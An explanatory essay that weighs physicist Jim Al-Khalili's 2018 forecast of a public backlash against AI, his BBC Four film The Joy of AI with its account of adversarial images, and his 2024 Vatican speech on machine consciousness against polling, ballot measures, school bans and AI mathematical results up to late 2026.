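The usual explanation is that AI helps the person using it, while GM soya mainly helped farmers and seed companies. That is surely much of the reason, as 34 per cent of people in 2003 saw no benefit to themselves from GM food. But shoppers did benefit from the cheap tomato purée, and the supermarkets dropped it anyway. A handful of retailers could remove GM ingredients for the whole country by changing suppliers, and no one has similar control over the public's access to AI. Refusing AI is also harder, so some of its wide use is not evidence of approval. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults, reported in King's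 College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

In the same survey, 42 per cent said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because they worried about privacy and security. This is the closest parallel in Britain to shoppers refusing GM food, though it is much milder than a boycott.

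### Opposition in the United States

Americans have done more than the British to turn opposition into votes and rules. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, citing a CNBC count. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

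The voters' reasons have little to do with GM food. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are objections to having a large industrial building nearby. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can share these objections, and more public education about AI wouldn't address them.

The school bans come closer to what Al-Khalili feared. In September 2026 New York City barred elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Public institutions are holding back from AI while private use continues, and children whose parents pay for AI tools at home will still have them. If AI helps children learn, the bans could increase inequality in the way he predicted, but if it mostly does their work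 for them, the bans may protect the pupils who have least help at home. Schools can also teach how AI works without letting pupils use it, so the bans don't rule out the lessons he wanted.

On 12 November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Al-Khalili had attributed much of the public's fear to science fiction and saw education as the cure, but this fear is hard to call a myth because the people building the technology have voiced it too.

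### Were the causes and effects the ones he described?

British evidence also counts against the idea that people reject AI because they don't understand it. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) found in *AI*, the report behind the King's College London figures, that the youngest adults were more likely than older people to use AI regularly and were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it, but were also more likely to limit their use and to think that AI had more risks than benefits. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* likewise found that people with good personal experiences of AI still worried about its effects on society. Teaching people about AI may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it probably won't prevent a backlash.

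His claim that people resent being left out has better support. Kate Devlin argues that people need real ways to choose when AI applies to them and to opt out where it matters. The think tank IPPR warned in April 2026 that an "AI backlash" could limit the government's options unless it shared the technology's benefits with the public. It described a growing coalition that includes people protesting over extreme risks, people in disputes about copyright and people worried about children's safety. These groups want different things, and much of their anger could come from accidents, lost income or distrust of the companies rather than from feeling left out.

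The political effects have been nearly the reverse of his forecast. British ministers have been enthusiastic about AI rather than treating it as a poisoned chalice. Keir Starmer wanted to make the country an AI "superpower", according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, and IPPR complained that policy focused too narrowly on speeding up AI's growth. Regulation has still been slow. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, noted that Labour promised binding rules for a handful of AI companies before the 2024 election, then chose a lighter approach in government. Yet 89 per cent of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker works, supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, TechRound reported. Al-Khalili expected regulation to be weak because the public would lose interest and leaders would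 follow. Instead, the public wanted more regulation than the government was willing to provide.

The surveys offer only limited evidence on public services, the part of his forecast that mattered most to him. In June 2026 just 4 per cent of adults said they would trust AI with decision-making in government, the lowest figure for any task the ONS listed. But DSIT found that 75 per cent were comfortable with the public sector searching data for patterns and trends, against 54 per cent for businesses. Hale (2026), in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*, reported a demand for more insight into how governments use AI, which is close to the transparency Al-Khalili had asked for. These findings measure attitudes, and a ministry can go on using AI that the public distrusts. If ministers do hold back, they are more likely to keep AI from deciding who gets a benefit or a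 visa than from sorting records.

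## How did he describe the technology in The Joy of AI, and how have his views moved since?

Al-Khalili tried to educate the public about AI in *The Joy of AI*, an hour-long documentary that Wingspan Productions made for BBC Four. It aired on 4 September 2018, the night before he warned of a backlash. In it he treated AI as a tool that nobody needed to fear. He still held most of that view when he spoke at the Vatican in 2024, but by then he also mentioned "existential threats" and had worked out a position on whether a machine could be conscious.

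### The film

BBC Four gave two nights to AI that week and used software from the BBC's research department to schedule the programmes, according to Broadcast's *Artificial intelligence takes over the BBC 4 schedule*. Al-Khalili's film covered the history of the field, the rise of machine learning and the recent success of neural networks. Wingspan Productions made the film, and its own account, *The Joy of AI*, lists the examples he used.

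One was the spam filter that catches "v!agr@" as well as "Viagra". A filter with a fixed list of banned words misses the disguised spelling, and if a programmer adds it to the list, spammers invent another. A filter that learns can count how often each string of characters appears in junk mail and in wanted mail. Hardly anyone writes "v!agr@" to a friend, so the disguise soon becomes better evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

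Al-Khalili also tried out a chatbot, to see how it kept a conversation going and where it began to struggle, and interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whose stated mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". At the briefing the next day, Al-Khalili put AI first because he thought it would dominate what happened with the other big problems. That is close to Hassabis's idea, but Al-Khalili thought the result could be bad.

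According to Wingspan's summary, Al-Khalili argued that AI "should enhance our lives, not replace us". "Should" could mean that he expected this or that he wanted it.

No newspaper reviews of the film appear to be available. Existing descriptions, including the distributor's entry, DCD Rights' *The Joy Of AI*, are publicity and don't show what critics or viewers thought of it. BBC Four showed the film again on 23 February 2026. TV Guide's listing, *The Joy of AI*, still described the chatbot as "cutting-edge", although it was more than seven years old by then.

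### How a dog becomes a trombone

The film also showed a computer mistaking a dog for a trombone after someone altered a few pixels in the picture. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

An image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories, takes in a picture as a list of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier's neural network multiplies these by weights (its adjustable settings), adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for each category. It then labels the picture with the highest-scoring category.

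In training, the software adjusts the weights until the right label usually gets the highest score. The network can use any pattern in the numbers that goes with "dog" in the training photographs, including textures too faint for people to notice. It doesn't have to rely on what a person would look for, such as ears and a tail.

To fool the network, an attacker takes a photograph that it labels correctly and works out how a slight change to each number in the image would affect the gap between the dog score and the trombone score. The network is one long formula, so calculus gives the answer for every number at once. Suppose "dog" leads by 10 points, and an invisible change to any one number moves the gap by only 0.0001. Changing all 150,528 numbers in the direction that favours "trombone" moves the gap by about 15 points, so the network labels the photograph "trombone". Random changes of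 the same size would mostly cancel out, so ordinary graininess in a photograph rarely changes the label. In real networks the effects don't add up so exactly, so the attacker usually takes small steps and recalculates after each one.

An attacker who can change only a few pixels has to change each of them much more. A program can find good ones by trial and error, altering a handful, checking the scores and keeping any changes that raise the score for trombone. A person looking at the result sees a dog with some odd dots on it.

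Al-Khalili made the same point in his interview with BBC Science Focus, saying that an AI could label a picture of a dog but "it doesn't know what a dog is". The altered pixels are good evidence for this, because a few dots wouldn't mislead anyone who knew what dogs were. They aren't conclusive, though, since optical illusions fool people who understand what they are looking at.

### Did the optimism fit the warning?

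Al-Khalili was less consistent on whether the machines were intelligent. He told the magazine that neural networks were "starting to show real intelligence by anyone's definition", but in his next answer said that what AI did was "still not intelligent in the way that we would talk about it". As evidence for the first claim, he cited a move by AlphaGo that looked silly at first but proved brilliant much later in the game. He also said that a learning machine builds "its own code", which is misleading because training changes the weights, not the code.

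He was reassuring about the danger of machines turning against people. He described the "Skynet scenario" of the *Terminator* films, in which a self-aware AI decides that it doesn't need humans, but said that people who work in AI were "much more optimistic that we can maintain control". He said that even an AI more intelligent than people would remain under human control. BBC Science Focus magazine promoted the same message in a podcast with him released before the broadcast, saying that people probably shouldn't fear AI destroying humanity.

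This is compatible with the next day's warning. In the film he argued against fear of the machines, while at the briefing he worried about companies, hackers, slow regulators and a public that nobody had consulted. If he thought a frightened public might turn against the technology, it made sense to make a cheerful documentary.

But his confidence that AI could be controlled came from the people building it, who were among those he wanted the public to question. He did not describe the safeguards they had in mind. He also said that AI was "coming so fast" that people needed to know what was over the horizon. If so, he should have concluded that "we shouldn't be afraid of it" only after the public conversation he was about to call for.

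### The Vatican speech

In 2023, Al-Khalili returned to AI in the 300th episode of *The Life Scientific*, recorded in front of an audience at the Royal Institution in London. His guest was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. According to the programme notes for *Michael Wooldridge on AI and sentient robots*, Wooldridge called the most common fears about AI "misplaced" and thought that science-fiction stories distracted people from deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio) and election disinformation. He was preparing that year's Christmas Lectures on AI, which the Royal Institution says the BBC broadcast in late December. These were Wooldridge's opinions, but Al-Khalili had said much the same in 2018.

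Al-Khalili set out his views in February 2024 at a workshop of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics. Pope Francis opened the event, according to the University of Surrey's *Humanity in the age of AI*. Vatican News (2024) reported that the academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, said humanity could now drive itself extinct through climate change, nuclear power or emerging technologies. Al-Khalili's prepared text, *Does science need to redefine the nature of humanity* (2024), was much calmer. He noted that his father, at 92, banked online and had smart speakers in his flat, and argued that inventions from the steam engine to the iPhone had changed people's lives without making them less human.

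He was firm that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had no understanding of what it said and was "no more self-aware than a virus". He said that if you stop in the middle of a conversation and go on holiday for a week, it isn't sitting there wondering when you will be back. This is true, because the model computes only while processing or producing text. But it doesn't rule out consciousness during that time, just as a patient's unconsciousness under general anaesthetic doesn't rule out consciousness before and after.

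He had also asked ChatGPT whether it was self-aware, and when it answered no, he joked that it was at least "honest". The answer isn't evidence either way, because developers train chatbots in how to respond to such questions. He conceded that no thinking had gone into the reply.

His general view of consciousness makes it harder to dismiss ChatGPT so quickly. He called himself a physicalist, someone who thinks everything that exists is physical. He thought consciousness was an emergent property, one that a whole system has but its parts lack. In his view, nobody could predict it by studying single neurons, just as nobody could predict the wetness of water from one molecule. He compared it to a dimmer switch, bright in humans and fainter in dogs, mice, spiders and flies, with no sharp boundary. On this view, it might also appear gradually in a machine as its processing became more complex.

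Al-Khalili dismissed ChatGPT as "just lines of code and algorithms", yet he described consciousness as "the result of software running on the hardware of the brain". If the mind is software, ChatGPT could be software and still be conscious. And if nobody can predict consciousness from the parts of a brain, looking at the parts of a program can't rule it out either. He could still have said that ChatGPT was too simple or wrongly organised to be conscious, but he would then have needed to say how much complexity is enough or which kind of organisation counts.

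Physicalism doesn't guarantee that machines can be conscious either, since consciousness could be entirely physical and still depend on living tissue, much as digestion depends on a gut and not on a simulation of one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a view of this kind in "The mythology of conscious AI", the prize-winning essay behind the Royal Institution's *The science of consciousness*. Al-Khalili came close to the issue when he suggested that the better question might be what distinguishes life from non-life. But he then said that he wouldn't require a machine to reproduce or metabolise before accepting that it was conscious, and he saw no reason why people couldn't one day create life artificially.

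He thought there was an "urgent need" to discuss international treaties on military AI. Most countries had signed treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and he believed most AI researchers were as unwilling to build AI-controlled weapons as chemists and biologists were to build theirs. He recognized the main difficulty, that a drone able to drop a bomb can also deliver a pizza. A ban would have to cover a use of the technology rather than the technology itself, and inspectors would find it hard to tell from the outside whether a person or a program had chosen a drone's target.

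He also raised legal problems. When a surgical robot that has learnt from experience makes a mistake, he said, nobody can attribute the failure to any one person. He expected people to be much less forgiving of a fatal crash by a driverless car than of one by a human driver, even if such cars had prevented many more deaths.

In a single sentence near the end, Al-Khalili said that the rapid advance of AI brought "many challenges, and potentially even existential threats", but he did not explain what those threats were or how likely he thought them. In 2018 he had answered the *Terminator* scenario by saying that people would stay in control, and in 2024 he gave no such assurance. This was a small change. He called the *Terminator* films "good fun" but wanted a more measured view of the risks, and he told his audience that thinking machines should not give anyone "an identity crisis".

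He ended by saying that AI would probably match human intelligence, intuition and creativity one day, but would never think or feel like a human, because being human also depends on relationships, culture, history and memory. Our Sunday Visitor, a Catholic newspaper, reported his speech under the subheading "AI will never be human". This fairly reflected his ending, but not his view that a machine might become conscious.

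### What he kept and what he left out

Much of the speech would have fitted into the 2018 film. Al-Khalili retold the story of AlphaGo's strange move, complained again about Hollywood and repeated that technology is neither good nor evil in itself. He still thought AI would change the world faster than earlier technologies had.

In the speech, Al-Khalili no longer ranked AI ahead of climate change. He didn't mention climate change, even though his host had just named it as a possible cause of extinction, and he didn't mention GM crops, cyberattacks or lost jobs either. He still wanted people to debate AI, but he gave governments the main responsibility for understanding it and didn't mention involving the public. This doesn't prove that he had changed his mind, because the academy had asked him what AI means for human nature, a subject that left little room for topics like the British labour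 market.

The speech appears to be his latest full statement on AI. In August 2025 he interviewed Neil Lawrence, who had been on his Manchester panel in 2018. According to the notes for that episode of The Life Scientific, *Neil Lawrence*, Lawrence wanted people to embrace AI with "a healthy dollop of scepticism", especially about the power of a "digital oligarchy". A year later, in a London newspaper interview about his new book on time, Al-Khalili included "taking a job that will be done by AI anyway" among the pressures facing young people (Maskell, 2026, *One day we might be able to rule time travel out*). He had told BBC Science Focus in 2018 that AI would also create jobs "that haven't been invented yet". The later remark is gloomier, but it takes up only half a sentence of the interview.

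### The 2024 claims in 2026

Al-Khalili told the Vatican workshop that AI technologies "aim to reproduce, and even surpass" human abilities including reasoning, planning and creativity "over the next few decades". He added that logical problem solving was already beginning to appear. Much of the work he expected to take decades took less than three years.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according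 to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People did less of the work in the next case. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, and the paper shows that the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one of the company's internal models found the argument, its researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. AI systems have also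 become much better at planning, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Al-Khalili was partly right about how this would happen. He had heard of Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that was supposed to add reinforcement learning to models like ChatGPT, so that they improved by trial, error and reward. He expected it in 2024, and that September OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this way to reason at length before answering. He warned his audience that Q* would still not be "thinking". He also expected progress from "semantic technologies", which store the meaning of data separately from a program's code, but the advances came mainly from neural networks.

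The proofs also weaken his point about understanding. He had said that ChatGPT merely gives people the sense that it understands. A fluent essay can give a false impression, but a proof that a computer has checked line by line is correct whatever impression it makes. One can still say that Claude doesn't understand prime numbers. In 2018, though, the machine's lack of understanding led to a visible mistake when it called a dog a trombone. If a system can help settle a question that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, we can no longer infer much about what it can't do from its supposed lack of understanding.

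His claim that AGI was "a long way" off is harder to judge, partly because he also said that nobody, including specialists, knew when it would come. He first gave the usual definition of AGI, and by that definition it is much closer than it was in 2024, although proving theorems is only one kind of human task. But he then said that true AGI would also need "what we might call emotions", and he criticized experts who called the models intelligent, saying they ignored "true sentience", which would include values or morality. No mathematical result can meet that requirement or show that it is mistaken.

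He didn't give a good reason for adding it. He relied on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divided human intelligence into several kinds, such as linguistic, spatial and interpersonal. These are abilities that researchers can test for in a machine. Interpersonal intelligence, for example, includes working out what someone else is feeling, which a machine might do well without feeling anything. Al-Khalili acknowledged this possibility when he described a "zombie" AGI that behaves as if it were conscious but isn't. The experts he criticised had claimed that the models could learn and reason, which a machine can do whether or not it is sentient.

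Nobody has settled the question of sentience since. Al Majalla's *Rapid tech innovation brings AI closer to consciousness* reports that Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI systems at Anthropic, put the chance that the models of 2025 were conscious to some degree at 15 per cent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers sees no fundamental divide between biological and artificial consciousness. According to Thought Economics, Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that we don't know whether AI could be conscious and don't yet know how to find out. If he is right, the 15 per cent figure is little more than a guess, and so was Al-Khalili's certainty about ChatGPT. Al-Khalili wanted people to be "prepared for the day that machines might develop true intelligence and consciousness". But if consciousness develops gradually, as he thought, there may be no such day, and people could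 argue for years about whether machines were already conscious.
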